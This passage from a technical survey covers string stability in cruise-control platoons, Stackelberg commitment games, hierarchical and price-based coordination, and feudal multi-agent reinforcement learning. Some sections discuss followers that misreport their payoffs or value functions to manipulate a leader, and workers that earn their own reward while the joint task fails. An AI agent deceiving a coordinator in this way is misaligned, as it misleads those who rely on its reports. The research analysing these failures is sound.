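With no time gap the left side is zero, so no choice of constants works. With $k_1 = k_2 = 0.2$ and a gap of 1.5 seconds, it is 1.05, which is still too small. Gunter and colleagues also found these values string unstable, with a delay of 0.1 seconds. With the same constants, a driver would need a gap of about 2.3 seconds, or 70 metres at motorway speed. A stronger response to differences in speed allows a shorter gap. For example, raising $k_2$ to 0.55 makes 1.5 seconds enough.

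### Tests on the road

Gunter and colleagues then tested whether cars on sale satisfy the condition. They recorded more than 1,200 miles of driving with seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers. In the two-car tests, a lead car changed speed on a schedule and the test car followed with its cruise control on. For example, the lead car alternated between 55 and 49 miles per hour, then between 55 and 45, and held each speed for at least 30 seconds. Satellite positioning receivers tracked both cars. The researchers fitted the model's constants and delay to each car's data, checked the result for string stability, and found that none of the seven cars met the condition.

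That conclusion applies to the fitted equations, because the researchers had no access to the manufacturers' code. They also tested one car model directly by having seven identical cars follow a leader in a single lane. A disturbance of 6 miles per hour at the front grew to 25 miles per hour at the back, where the last car's cruise control disengaged. If all seven followers amplified the disturbance equally, each multiplied it by about 1.23.

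A string unstable system enlarges waves of some frequencies, but a disturbance made up mostly of other frequencies can die out. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) fitted the same kind of model to a 2015 luxury electric car and found the car string unstable at both its shortest and its longest following setting. In the paper's simulations, platoons of up to 15 such cars still damped some disturbances.

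Cooperative adaptive cruise control adds radio links between the cars, so it can combine a time gap with information about the leader. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control in Real Traffic Situations* (Milanés, Shladover and colleagues, 2014) describes a system fitted to four Infiniti M56 saloons. Each follower received the target speed of the car ahead by radio, so it could start to react before that car had visibly changed speed. It also corrected for errors in its time gaps to the car ahead and to the leader. Because the follower might hit the car ahead, the correction for that gap was about two and a half to three times as strong as the correction for the gap to the leader.

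The shortest setting was 0.6 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for the factory cruise control. At 30 metres per second, this shortens the gap from 33 metres to 18. Milanés and colleagues measured how the cars respond to commands and calculated that no wave would grow during acceleration or braking. They also compared the system with the factory version in real traffic, where other drivers cut in. Most of the support for string stability comes from the calculation, because a disturbance in a group of four cars passes only three links. A gain of 1.05 per link would enlarge it by 16%, which might be hard to notice in ordinary traffic. Milanés and Shladover built models of both kinds of cruise control from road data in *Modeling Cooperative and Autonomous Adaptive Cruise Control Dynamic Responses Using Experimental Data*, which Gunter and colleagues cite on how a connected system can be string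 stable.

More recently, Calvert and van Arem (2020) field-tested cooperative vehicles in traffic on a main road. The vehicles operated well and could drive in platoons at shorter time gaps than human drivers keep. Short gaps use the road efficiently, but they are not by themselves evidence that disturbances shrink.

### What the calculations assume

To calculate a gain, an engineer has to know how each follower responds to what it measures, and this is known far better for a lorry than for a language model. Seiler and colleagues assume identical, linear vehicles and accept that every real platoon violates this to some degree, for instance through wind drag. Milanés and colleagues write that earlier analyses overestimated how much production cruise control would steady traffic because they ignored its slow response. An engineer can sometimes start without a model. Gao, Jiang and colleagues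 (2018), in *Leader-to-Formation Stability of Multi-Agent Systems*, give a method that learns a controller from live measurements when the followers' dynamics are unknown, and they prove a leader-to-formation bound for the result. They demonstrate the method numerically, and it still needs data on the followers' states and inputs.

The calculated gain also applies only to small, continuous deviations. A linear model uses the same gain for a deviation of a centimetre as for one of a hundred metres, but a car's acceleration and braking are limited. On the Infinitis, the factory system capped acceleration at 0.1 g and braking at 0.28 g. Once a car is braking at its limit, it cannot brake harder in response to a larger disturbance, so the gain no longer applies. When the last car in Gunter and colleagues' platoon dropped out of cruise control, its behaviour jumped in a way that the fitted equations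 do not include.

Finally, delay needs an upper limit. The gap a car needs grows with the delay, so no fixed time gap is long enough if measurements can arrive arbitrarily late. In the time-gap model with $k_1 = k_2 = 0.2$, a sensor delay of half a second raises the shortest string-stable gap from 2.3 seconds to at least 2.9. Milanés and colleagues designed their controller as if radio messages arrived instantly, which was reasonable because their cars lost very few messages. They also report that unreliable communication was one of the main problems at a 2011 competition in the Netherlands, where nine vehicles from different European institutions tried to drive as a two-lane platoon.

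## What a leader gains by committing first

The followers described so far have obeyed rules that a designer gave them, but many followers choose for themselves, as drivers do when a road operator sets a toll. The leader then has to predict their choices before it commits. The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg analysed such a case in 1934, with two firms deciding how much to produce. The firm that fixes its output first gains an advantage because its rival has to adapt. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) recounts Thomas Schelling's later point that a leader gains such an advantage only if it cannot take the commitment back and can reliably tell the follower about it.

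### The leader's problem contains the follower's

Let $x$ be the leader's strategy and $y$ the follower's reply, with payoffs $u_L(x,y)$ and $u_F(x,y)$. The leader solves

$$\max_x \; u_L(x, y^*(x)), \qquad \text{where } y^*(x) \text{ maximises } u_F(x,y) \text{ over } y$$

The leader works out the follower's best reply to each strategy the leader could commit to, then commits to the one with the best outcome for itself. This strategy and the follower's reply form a Stackelberg equilibrium. If the follower has several equally good replies, the usual convention is that it picks the one that is best for the leader.

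*Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2006) illustrates this with a small game. The leader picks a row and the follower picks a column. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first, then the follower's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both choose at once, the top row earns the leader one more than the bottom row whatever the follower does. The follower can therefore expect the leader to choose the top row, so it chooses left and the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits to the bottom row, the follower's best reply is right and the leader gets 3. The leader loses 1 by giving up the top row but gains 2 because the follower switches from left to right.

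The leader can do even better by committing to choose its row at random. Suppose it plays the top row with probability $p$, and the follower knows $p$ but not which row is drawn. The follower's average payoff is $p$ from left and $1-p$ from right, so it chooses right as long as $p$ is at most one half. The leader then averages $4p + 3(1-p) = 3 + p$, which reaches 3.5 at $p = 1/2$.

If the leader plays the top row exactly half the time, the follower is indifferent between left and right, and the leader would average only 1.5 if the follower chose left. Without the convention that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, the leader could get 3.49 or 3.499, but no commitment would be best because another could always get slightly closer to 3.5. A cautious leader might play the top row 49% of the time, giving up a hundredth of a point to make right strictly better for the follower.

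### Computing the best commitment

Conitzer and Sandholm's method handles each possible reply separately. For a reply $j$, it finds the probabilities $x_i$ of the leader's actions that solve

$$\max_x \sum_i x_i\, u_L(i,j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i\, u_F(i,j) \ge \sum_i x_i\, u_F(i,k) \;\text{ for every } k$$

The constraint ensures that $j$ is a best reply. This is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even when it is large. In the example, the program for left requires $p \ge 1/2$ and gives the leader at most 2, while the program for right gives 3.5, so the leader takes the second solution. There is one program for each of the follower's actions, so the whole calculation takes polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's.

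With three players, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that have none known. It is also NP-hard with a single follower if the leader knows only how likely each of the follower's possible sets of payoffs is. The method would then need one program for every combination of replies, so a follower with ten possible sets of payoffs and two actions would require 1,024 programs.

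Several followers may also interfere with one another. *Leadership in Singleton Congestion Games* studies followers that each choose one resource, such as a road, whose cost depends on how many others use it. In general, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee the leader a result within even a polynomial factor of the best one, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem becomes easy if everyone has access to the same resources and costs only rise or only fall as more players use a resource.

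### When committing cannot hurt

In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) prove that a leader's equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as its payoffs when both players choose at the same time. This is partly because the leader can always commit to its strategy from a Nash equilibrium, and the follower's strategy in that equilibrium is already a best reply. If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, the leader therefore gets at least its Nash payoff.

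This argument requires that the leader can commit to a lottery. If a footballer has to announce which side a penalty will go to, the goalkeeper saves it. Announcing that a fair coin toss will decide the side does no harm, provided the goalkeeper does not see the coin. In security work, an attacker can learn the odds a defender uses by watching the patrols for a while. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) extends the theory to defenders whose actions are only partly visible, such as when an attacker can watch the uniformed guards but not the plain-clothes ones.

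A leader may also be able to rule out some of its actions without committing to one specific action. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* finds that if the leader's options divide into separate ranges and it commits to one range, its payoff lies between what it would get with no commitment and with full commitment. With other sets of options, the leader can get less than its lowest payoff from choosing at the same time as the follower.

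Some leaders can also promise payments. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies a leader that commits to a strategy and to payments that depend on the outcome. Payments do not help in the game above, but they would if the top right cell were worth 6 to the leader instead of 4. The leader would then get 4.5 from an even lottery and 5 from playing the top row and paying the follower 1 for choosing right.

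### Followers that want the same result

Commitment helps agents with a common goal in a different way, by letting the leader steer them to the best joint result. Suppose two programmers each choose cents or euros, and the finished program is worth 10 to each of them if both use cents, 6 if both use euros (because of rounding errors), and nothing if they differ. If each expects the other to use euros, neither gains by switching alone, so they may be stuck at 6. If one commits to cents first, the other's best reply is cents and both get 10. Committing to a lottery between cents and euros would not improve on this, since an average of the possible results cannot exceed the best one.

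Here, commitment selects one of the equilibria that already existed. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games (2016)* proves a more general version for two players. Except in games with certain ties in the payoffs, if the leader's best commitment is a single action and not a lottery, that action and the follower's reply form a Nash equilibrium. If the leader preferred another action given that reply, it could add a small chance of that action to its commitment without changing the reply. It would then gain, so the single action would not have been the best commitment. In Conitzer and Sandholm's game, for example, committing to the bottom row is good, but adding some chance of the top row is better.

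With three workers, a commitment by one may not be enough. In the web shop, the program scores 1 if all three use the same unit and 0 otherwise. Once one worker has committed to cents, the other two can never score lower by using cents than by using euros. But if each expects the other to use euros, each expects to score 0 whichever unit it uses. Both using euros is therefore still an equilibrium, though a very weak one, and the workers avoid it if each chooses cents whenever doing so can't lower its score.

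### When the follower's view is imperfect

All this assumes that the follower sees the commitment. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) argued that even a slight amount of noise in what the follower sees removes the leader's advantage. Huck and Müller tested a game similar to his, with these payoffs in German marks:

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
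| Leader plays C | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower sees the leader's action perfectly, the leader commits to S, the follower matches it, and the leader earns 4.80 instead of the 3.20 it would get if both chose at once. Now suppose the follower sees the wrong action 1% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader always plays S, it will treat a signal of C as an error and play S anyway. The leader could then earn 6.40 by switching to C, so no equilibrium has the leader always playing S. If neither player randomizes, the only equilibrium is for both to play C and the follower to ignore the signal.

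Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this conclusion depends on excluding lotteries. Huck and Müller's game with error rate $\varepsilon$ also has an equilibrium in which the leader plays S with probability $1-\varepsilon$. The follower plays S after seeing S, and plays S with probability $(1-4\varepsilon)/(2-4\varepsilon)$ after seeing C. The leader keeps most of its advantage, averaging about 4.78 marks at an error rate of 1% and 4.60 at 10%. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) reach a similar conclusion for larger groups in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*. Except in games with special payoffs, small noise leaves at least one noise-free outcome nearly intact, though not necessarily all of them.

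Since the noisy game has several equilibria, Huck and Müller ran an experiment to see how people play it. They assigned 20 economics students as leaders and 20 as followers to each error rate. Each student played five rounds, with a new partner each time. The table shows how many of the 20 leaders played S.

| Chance of a wrong signal | Round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 | 14 |
| 1% | 13 | 19 |
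| 10% | 7 | 14 |

In the noisiest version of Huck and Müller's experiment, the results seemed at first to fit Bagwell's prediction, but most leaders had learned to commit by the end. Bagwell's argument requires followers to disregard a signal that is usually right, but in the last round at 10% noise, 19 of the 20 followers acted on the signal they saw.

A follower may also have to give up some of its payoff to see the leader's action. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, a small loss of this kind removes the leader's advantage in many standard games, for much the same reason as noise does. A follower that is sure of the leader's action has no reason to give up payoff to check it, so the leader has no reason to keep to its commitment. The advantage returns if the players sometimes make mistakes. It can also survive among fully rational players who decide how closely to look. Pelosse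 (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, shows this for contests where the second player can give up some payoff for a more precise signal.

These objections matter much less when everyone wants the same result. A leader that has chosen cents, and gets 10 only if its partner also uses cents, gains nothing by secretly switching to euros. If its message arrives wrong 1% of the time, the partner may sometimes pick the wrong unit, but the equilibrium still holds. Locking the price file in the web shop therefore mainly guards against accidental changes, unless the leader has interests of its own or lies.

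### When the leader is wrong about the follower

In Conitzer and Sandholm's game, suppose the leader believes the follower gets 1 in the top left cell, but the follower actually gets 1.2. If the leader commits to playing each row half the time, the follower now earns 0.6 from left and 0.5 from right. The follower chooses left and the leader averages 1.5, less than it would have got without committing. If the leader had played the top row only 40% of the time, the follower would still have chosen right and the leader would have averaged 3.4. A leader that is unsure of the follower's payoffs should therefore stay away from the point where the follower's best reply changes, even though the best commitment in theory often lies exactly there.

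A follower can also exploit the leader's uncertainty about its payoffs. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies followers that behave as if they had different payoffs. In the example, an honest follower averages 0.5 against the even lottery. If it pretends that the top left cell is worth 9 to it, the leader calculates that the follower will choose right only if the top row comes up at most 10% of the time, and commits to 10%. The follower then averages 0.9 and the leader 3.1. The leader can't detect the lie from the follower's reply, because the follower's true payoffs also make right the better choice at those odds.

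Gan and colleagues show that a leader can reduce its losses by planning for deception. The leader announces in advance how it will respond to each type of behaviour, and chooses those responses knowing that the follower may be faking. In this example, the leader could play the even lottery whatever the follower claims, but only because it already knows the true payoffs. When the follower could be one of several types, a response that suits one type may give another a reason to imitate it. Gan and colleagues prove that finding the best plan is computationally hard in several versions of the problem, although finding the best commitment against a single honest follower is easy.

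### A robot that prepares the room for the next one

A leader can also ask the follower what it needs, as in *Leave It Better Than Found* by Gomez Andreu, Amir and colleagues (2026). In one example, a cleaning robot has to move a table to reach the dust under it. A second robot, which cannot move tables, then has to cross the room, and it fails if the first robot has left the table in the way.

The two robots trained separately, so the leader has no model of how the follower moves. Instead, the follower shares its value function $V_F(w)$, which estimates how much reward it can expect if it starts with the room in state $w$. Many learning agents already compute such a function during training. The leader plans its movements to maximise

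$$J_L + \alpha\,(1-\beta(w))\,V_F(w)$$

after adjusting both terms to comparable scales. $J_L$ is the leader's own expected reward and $\alpha$ is the weight it gives to the follower. This leader therefore cares about the follower's success as well as its own, unlike a standard Stackelberg leader. But it also moves first and predicts how the follower will fare as a result, and the follower cannot undo what it did.

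The factor $\beta$ reduces the weight of the follower's estimates for rooms unlike those it trained in, where they are unreliable. The leader measures the average distance from $w$ to the five most similar states in the training data. It uses the estimate in full if that distance is ordinary ($\beta = 0$) and ignores it if the state is very unusual ($\beta = 1$).

Gomez Andreu and colleagues tested the method in five simulated scenarios. In the three warehouse scenarios, one robot puts an object in one of three transfer areas and another collects it. The table gives the follower's success rate.

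| Scenario | Leader ignores follower | Leader uses $V_F$ with $\beta$ | Leader uses $V_F$ without $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving base carries an arm to an object | 32.7% | 81.2% | 93.8% |
| Obstacle in a room with a narrow exit | 45.8% | 83.6% | 84.7% |
| Warehouse | 99.3% | 99.8% | 58.3% |
| Warehouse, follower cannot use the middle area | 49.8% | 89.9% | 32.5% |
| Warehouse, follower never trained on the middle area | 85.4% | 98.2% | 73.9% |

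The full method produced an average gain of 27.9 percentage points, and the leader succeeded at its own task at least as often as before. A leader that planned in the same way but gave the follower no weight produced no consistent gain, so the benefit came from the value function rather than from better planning. Without $\beta$, sharing the value function did serious harm in the warehouses, because the follower wrongly rated places between its familiar transfer areas as good and the leader put objects there. In the first scenario, $\beta$ discarded estimates that happened to be useful.

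In 20 trials with real robots and a table, the follower's success rate rose from 30% to 70%, and the leader always succeeded. The sample is small, but the effect is large. Gomez Andreu and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a truthful follower. A malicious follower could report a false value function and get the leader to arrange the room badly or dangerously. The two robots must also describe the room in the same terms, which robots from different makers may not do.

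### A chain of command with a fee for delegating

A leader that can do the work itself also has to decide whether to delegate it. *History Matters* by Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026) models a chain in which agent A can delegate to B, and B can delegate to C, but only one of them carries out the task. A is the most capable and most expensive. Each agent knows what the others can do and what they charge.

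The experiment used three language models to answer school mathematics questions from GSM8K, a public test set. A was Nemotron 3 Ultra, and B and C were small Llama 3.2 models with 3 billion and 1 billion parameters. Each handoff added a fee of 5% of the cost of solving the question. A batch contained 32 questions, with up to three attempts at each. The score was the number of correct answers, minus the number of questions that failed three times, minus 100 points per dollar spent.

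After training, the chain scored 27.56 per batch, compared with 23.90 when A answered everything. It cost 3.3 cents instead of 6.3, and its accuracy was 98.2% instead of 97.1%. It scored higher and cost less in all 20 repetitions. At 100 points per dollar, the 3-cent saving accounts for about 3 of the 3.66 points gained. B answered most of the questions, A a sizeable share, and C almost none.

The small gain in accuracy may be partly due to the set-up. Lu and colleagues stored each model's answers in advance and reused them, so if A got a question wrong, asking A again may have returned the same wrong answer, whereas the chain could try a different model.

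Lu and colleagues also tested a version in which any agent could delegate to any other and several could answer at once. It scored 25.20, while the coordinator trained on the chain scored 28.70 on the same questions. They attribute the gap partly to more frequent use of C and to several agents answering the same question. However, this version had to learn to choose among 189 combinations of actions, while the chain had only three routes, so the gap may reflect the difference in learning difficulty as much as any advantage of hierarchy.

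In both versions, Lu and colleagues trained one central coordinator and left the three models unchanged. The experiment therefore shows that selective delegation can save money when one program makes all the decisions, but not whether a chain would work if A, B and C each pursued its own objective.

Two other parts of the same paper do give agents separate interests. In a calculated two-step example, A can first give up 0.1 so that B gains 1, and B can later help A gain 9 without losing anything. If B follows the rule "help A only if A helped me", A averages 8.9 and B averages 6. If B's choice can depend only on the current state, A has no reason to help and B averages 5. B's rule works like a commitment, and A can believe it because B loses nothing by keeping to it.

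When helping lowers an agent's own reward, its promise to help needs something to enforce it. Lu and colleagues trained two agents that took turns over 20 steps, where helping lowered the helper's reward by 1 and raised the other's by 100. Each agent learned only from its own reward, and both ended up never helping and getting no reward. When each had one unit of internal money, which it could pay the other for help, both helped on every turn and got a total reward of 990 each. The rules required an agent to help once it had been paid.

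## How a goal is divided between levels

A leader that delegates work has to divide its goal into smaller ones. In hierarchical control, goals pass down from each level to the next and results pass back up. *Hierarchical Control Systems* (Findeisen, 1978) describes layers that decide at different intervals and coordinators that divide one goal among units working in parallel. In both cases, only the lowest units act on the process. The levels above set these units' tasks but do not override their decisions.

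### Longer horizons higher up

Findeisen's example is a water supply with many reservoirs. The top layer plans the amount of stored water over a year, using a rough model that leaves out the smaller reservoirs or lumps them together. Its plan includes a target for the end of the first month. The middle layer plans that month in more detail and passes down a target for the end of the first day. The lowest layer plans the day for every reservoir and sets the actual outflows. Each layer solves a problem of the form

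$$\max_m \int_0^T f_0(x,m,z)\,dt \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{x} = f(x,m,z)$$

where $x$ is the stored water, $m$ the outflows and $z$ the outside influences, such as rain. The lower two layers must also end at the target from above. The horizon $T$ is a year, a month or a day, and $x$ becomes more detailed at each step down.

If the top layer used the full model, it would already have calculated the day's outflows, and the lower layers would only repeat its work. A rough model is enough because the details of today's reservoirs have little influence on the distant future, which nobody can predict in detail. After a day, the middle layer plans again from the measured water levels, and the top layer does the same less often. Without these measurements, the system would in effect fix the whole year's daily targets at the start, and forecast errors would go uncorrected.

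The upper level also has to choose a command that determines the result. Findeisen gives the example of a tank with one controller for the inflow and another for the outflow. If the upper level sets both to the best rate, the flows match but the liquid stays at whatever height it had before. The upper level can avoid this by setting the height of the liquid. In a chemical reactor that yields more the fuller it is, a full tank is always best, so the upper level can set the height once and leave every later adjustment to the lower level.

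### Why the lower level must settle first

An upper level often saves computation by calculating the best setting as if the process were steady. Findeisen explains that this works if the process reaches each new setting long before the next one is due. A process that responds slowly spends most of its time moving between settings, so the calculation is based on conditions that hardly ever occur.

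An upper level that corrects its commands too soon can also cause oscillation. Suppose a planner's target for a factory line is 10 units an hour, and a new command takes two hours to affect the output. Every hour, the planner subtracts the current output from 10 and adds the result to its last command.

| Hour | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
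| New command | 10 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

At hour 1, the planner orders another 10 units because its first command has not taken effect yet. The output then swings between 0 and 20 forever. With a delay of three hours, the swings would grow by about 15% an hour. With the original delay, the output reaches 10 and stays there if the planner waits two hours between corrections. If it corrects every hour but by only half the difference, the swings die out. Followers that act on late measurements of their leader overshoot for the same reason.

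### Coordination by price

A coordinator may have to divide a resource among workers that act at the same time. Suppose two workers want 8 and 6 units of computing time, but only 10 are available. Each measures its loss by the square of its shortfall. The upper level could ask for both loss functions and calculate the best division itself. It can also announce a price $p$ per unit and let each worker minimise its loss plus its payment:

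$$(8-x_1)^2 + p x_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad (6-x_2)^2 + p x_2$$

The workers then ask for $x_1 = 8 - p/2$ and $x_2 = 6 - p/2$, a total of $14 - p$. At a price of 4, the total equals the limit of 10. The workers get 6 and 4, each 2 units less than they would ask for at a price of zero.

The upper level can find this price without knowing the workers' losses. After each round, it adds $a$ times the excess demand to the price:

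$$p_{k+1} = p_k + a(14 - p_k - 10), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p_{k+1} - 4 = (1-a)(p_k - 4)$$

Each round multiplies the price error by $1-a$, so the price converges only if $a$ is between 0 and 2. If the price starts at 0 and $a = 0.5$, the next prices are 2, 3 and 3.5. With $a = 1$, the price reaches 4 in one round. With $a = 1.5$, it overshoots to 6, falls to 3 and rises to 4.5, but each error is half the size of the last. With $a = 2$, the price alternates between 0 and 8, and demand between 14 and 6.

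The workers must respond to the current price before it changes again. If their requests arrive one round late, the price converges only for $a$ below 1, and at 1 it oscillates as the factory's output does. The limit on $a$ also falls as the group grows. Ten such workers together respond five times as strongly as two, so $a$ must be below 0.4 even without a delay. The upper level therefore needs to know roughly how strongly demand responds to the price.

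At a price of 0, the workers ask for 14 units when only 10 exist. The upper level must either find the right price before anyone uses the resource or have a rule for cutting requests until then. The upper level also relies on honest answers, since a worker with interests of its own might understate its demand to lower the price. Price coordination does leave the workers some independence. Findeisen (1977), in *Multilevel Structures for On-Line Dynamic Control*, notes that local units under this method repeatedly solve short-horizon problems of their own.

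### When local answers add up

Mesarović, Macko and Takahara generalized this idea in a congress paper printed in IFAC's *Control of Large Scale Systems* (1969). They distinguish the overall problem from the lower units' problems and the coordinator's own. If the coordinator solves the overall problem itself, it gets the right answer, but the lower units only carry out orders and the hierarchy has no purpose. The designer's task is to find the coordinator an easier problem whose solution still leads to the best overall result. In the price example, the coordinator looks for one number, however many workers there are.

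Price coordination is a case of what Mesarović and colleagues call the interaction balance principle. Each unit chooses its own action and requests what it wants from the rest of the system. The coordinator changes the units' goals until these requests match what the units would actually receive. Here, each worker can receive only what the other leaves, so this happens when their requests add up to 10.

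This division is also the best one. In any other division of the 10 units, the workers' payments at a price of 4 would still total 40. Each worker has already minimised its loss plus its payment, so no other division can lower the sum of the two. Since total payments stay the same, no other division can lower the total loss either. It is 8 at shares of 6 and 4, for example, and 10 if each worker gets 5. Mesarović and colleagues prove the same for any system whose overall cost is the sum of the units' costs, provided the terms that the coordinator adds cancel out when the requests match. (Payments that always total 40 have the same effect, because a constant does not change which division is best.)

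There may be no price at which the requests match. Suppose each worker needs 6 units to do its job and has no use for fewer. Both ask for 6 at low prices and for none at high prices. At the price where they switch, each is indifferent, so one gets the resource only if they happen to break the tie differently. One of the theorems that guarantee a match requires, among other conditions, strictly convex costs, which in the original example means that each further unit of shortfall costs more than the last.

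A coordinator may also predict what each unit will receive from the others and revise its predictions until they come true. Mesarović and colleagues call this interaction prediction, and they stress that a designer has to establish when correct predictions lead to the best result. Sometimes they don't. The two programmers would both earn more if they used cents, but if the coordinator tells each that the other will use euros, each will use euros too. The prediction is then correct, but both earn less.

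### Managers that learn

In all these examples, an engineer knows what to ask of the lower level. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and adjusts its policy towards those that earn more reward. *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993) applied this to a hierarchy in which managers learn which commands to give and the levels below learn how to carry them out.

In one test of hierarchical control, a simulated maze was divided into quarters, then each quarter into four again, and so on down to single squares. Each region has a manager. A manager at a middle level can order a move north, south, east or west to the next region, or a search for the goal within the present one. The manager below takes this order into account, and only the lowest level moves the agent.

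Two rules govern the system. Under reward hiding, a manager rewards a sub-manager for carrying out its order, whether or not that helps with the manager's own task. Under information hiding, a sub-manager is not told what order its manager received, and a manager sees the state of the maze only in as much detail as its own orders use. In a maze of 1,024 squares, the manager that chooses between quarters needs to distinguish only four places. This manager is also told whether the level below carried out the order and at what cost.

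In a maze of that size, the feudal system was slower at first than ordinary Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each situation. The feudal system later learned to reach the goal much faster. A similar pattern appeared after Dayan and Hinton moved the goal, because the lower levels had already learned to move through the maze. Dayan and Hinton made little effort to tune the settings, so the comparison is only rough.

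Hiding information from a manager can also cause trouble. The manager sees only which quarter the agent is in, but whether an order to go east succeeds may depend on where in the quarter the agent stands, for example if a wall blocks part of the boundary. Dayan and Hinton warn that such missing detail can make a problem impossible to solve at the higher levels.

### Several workers under one manager

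Dayan and Hinton's managers direct only one sub-manager at a time. In *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2019), one manager directs several workers that act simultaneously. The manager receives the reward for the whole task. It sends each worker a message, and a fixed rule turns the message into that worker's reward.

In Ahilan and Dayan's main test, a speaker that cannot move sees which coloured landmark each listener should reach. The listeners can move and see the landmarks, but they do not know their targets. The speaker acts as manager and names a landmark for each listener, who receives a higher reward the closer it is to that landmark. Ahilan and Dayan compared this with two methods in which all agents share the task reward. One uses every agent's observations during training, and the other trains each agent on its own information.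 The table gives the average task reward per listener after training, where values closer to zero are better.

| Listeners | Landmarks | Manager and workers | Shared reward, pooled information | Shared reward, own information | Always go to the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −6.63 | −6.58 | −14.26 | −17.28 |
| 1 | 12 | −7.79 | −15.96 | −19.32 | −19.56 |
| 5 | 6 | −7.17 | −18.47 | −19.73 | −18.95 |
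| 10 | 6 | −8.96 | −19.80 | −21.19 | −18.95 |

With three landmarks and one listener, the hierarchy had no advantage, and the method with pooled information learned in less than half the time. With ten listeners, both shared-reward methods did worse than a listener that always goes to the middle of the landmarks. However, Ahilan and Dayan chose in advance what each of the manager's messages meant, while the other methods had to learn a language as well as the task. The results are therefore at least as much evidence for the value of a good list of subgoals as for the value of hierarchy.

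In a harder test, three workers had to cover three of six landmarks without colliding. The hierarchy covered more than twice as many targets as the method with pooled information, with less than a quarter of the collisions. When one worker was faster than the others, the manager always sent it to the most distant target.

### When a worker succeeds and the whole fails

With reward hiding, a worker can earn its full reward while the task fails, so a worker's high reward is not evidence that the group is succeeding. If the manager (the speaker) names the red landmark when the target is green, the worker (the listener) still earns its full reward by going to red. In Ahilan and Dayan's runs, the listener's reward rose while the untrained speaker was still naming landmarks more or less at random.

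Dayan and Hinton reward a sub-manager for obeying its manager's order even if this doesn't solve the manager's problem, so that the lower levels can learn useful skills before the upper levels know which skills they need. A sub-manager that disobeys an order gets no reward, even if it solves its manager's problem by accident.

This can also happen when every subgoal seems sensible. In the web shop, an orchestrator might tell each worker in writing to make the tests for its own files pass. All three workers can succeed, but if one uses cents and the others use euros, the shop will charge the wrong amounts. Price coordination avoids such failures when Mesarović's conditions hold, because the workers' modified goals then add up to the overall goal, but subgoals in general need not add up. The manager therefore has to learn from the joint result, which requires a test of that result.

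### When the workers keep changing

Ahilan and Dayan point out that a manager can also judge a subgoal before the worker has learned to reach it. Suppose a near landmark is worth 5 points and a distant one 10. An untrained worker reaches the near one 80% of the time and the distant one 10% of the time, so they yield 4 points and 1 point on average. The manager keeps choosing the near landmark, so the worker never practises reaching the distant one. With practice, the worker might have reached it 90% of the time, for an average of 9 points.

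Ahilan and Dayan therefore trained only the workers for the first 10 of the 100 rounds, while the manager set subgoals but did not learn. They also made the manager keep each subgoal for 8 of the 25 steps in an episode, because a worker cannot make progress toward a target that changes at every step. Keeping subgoals for longer mattered more than the early training. Without the early training, the hierarchy still did better than both alternatives, but when subgoals changed at every step, it did about as well as the method with pooled information. Holding a subgoal for just one extra step greatly improved the result. Repeating messages did not help the method with pooled information, so the benefit came from giving workers time to pursue a subgoal.

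As another safeguard, Dayan and Hinton's managers update their estimates only when the levels below have carried out their orders, so they do not credit an order with a result that had a different cause. Lu and colleagues avoided the problem in their chain of language models by training only the coordinator.

### Working with an unfamiliar partner

Some recent methods replace a manager's orders with information that all the agents share. Moore describes one such method, HC-MARL (Feng et al., 2024), which trains agents to reach a consensus that guides each agent's actions without direct communication. An agent has no such shared training with a new partner.

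*Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) studies this problem in a simulated kitchen based on the video game Overcooked. Two players prepare and deliver soup, and the team earns 20 points per delivery. The hierarchy is inside one player, which has no authority over its partner.

The agent's design builds on options, which Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced in 1999. An option combines a policy for choosing actions over several steps with a rule for when to stop. The upper level picks an option and waits until it ends. If an option lasts three steps and earns 0, 0 and 10 points, and each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth, the upper level values the option at 8.1. In the kitchen, the upper level picks one of five or six options, which Ahmad and colleagues call skills, based on how the partner plays.

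If both levels learn only from the team's reward, the skills tend to become copies of one another, and the upper level has nothing to choose between. Ahmad and colleagues therefore give the lower level an extra reward for keeping them distinct:

$$r_{\text{extra}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s,z)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

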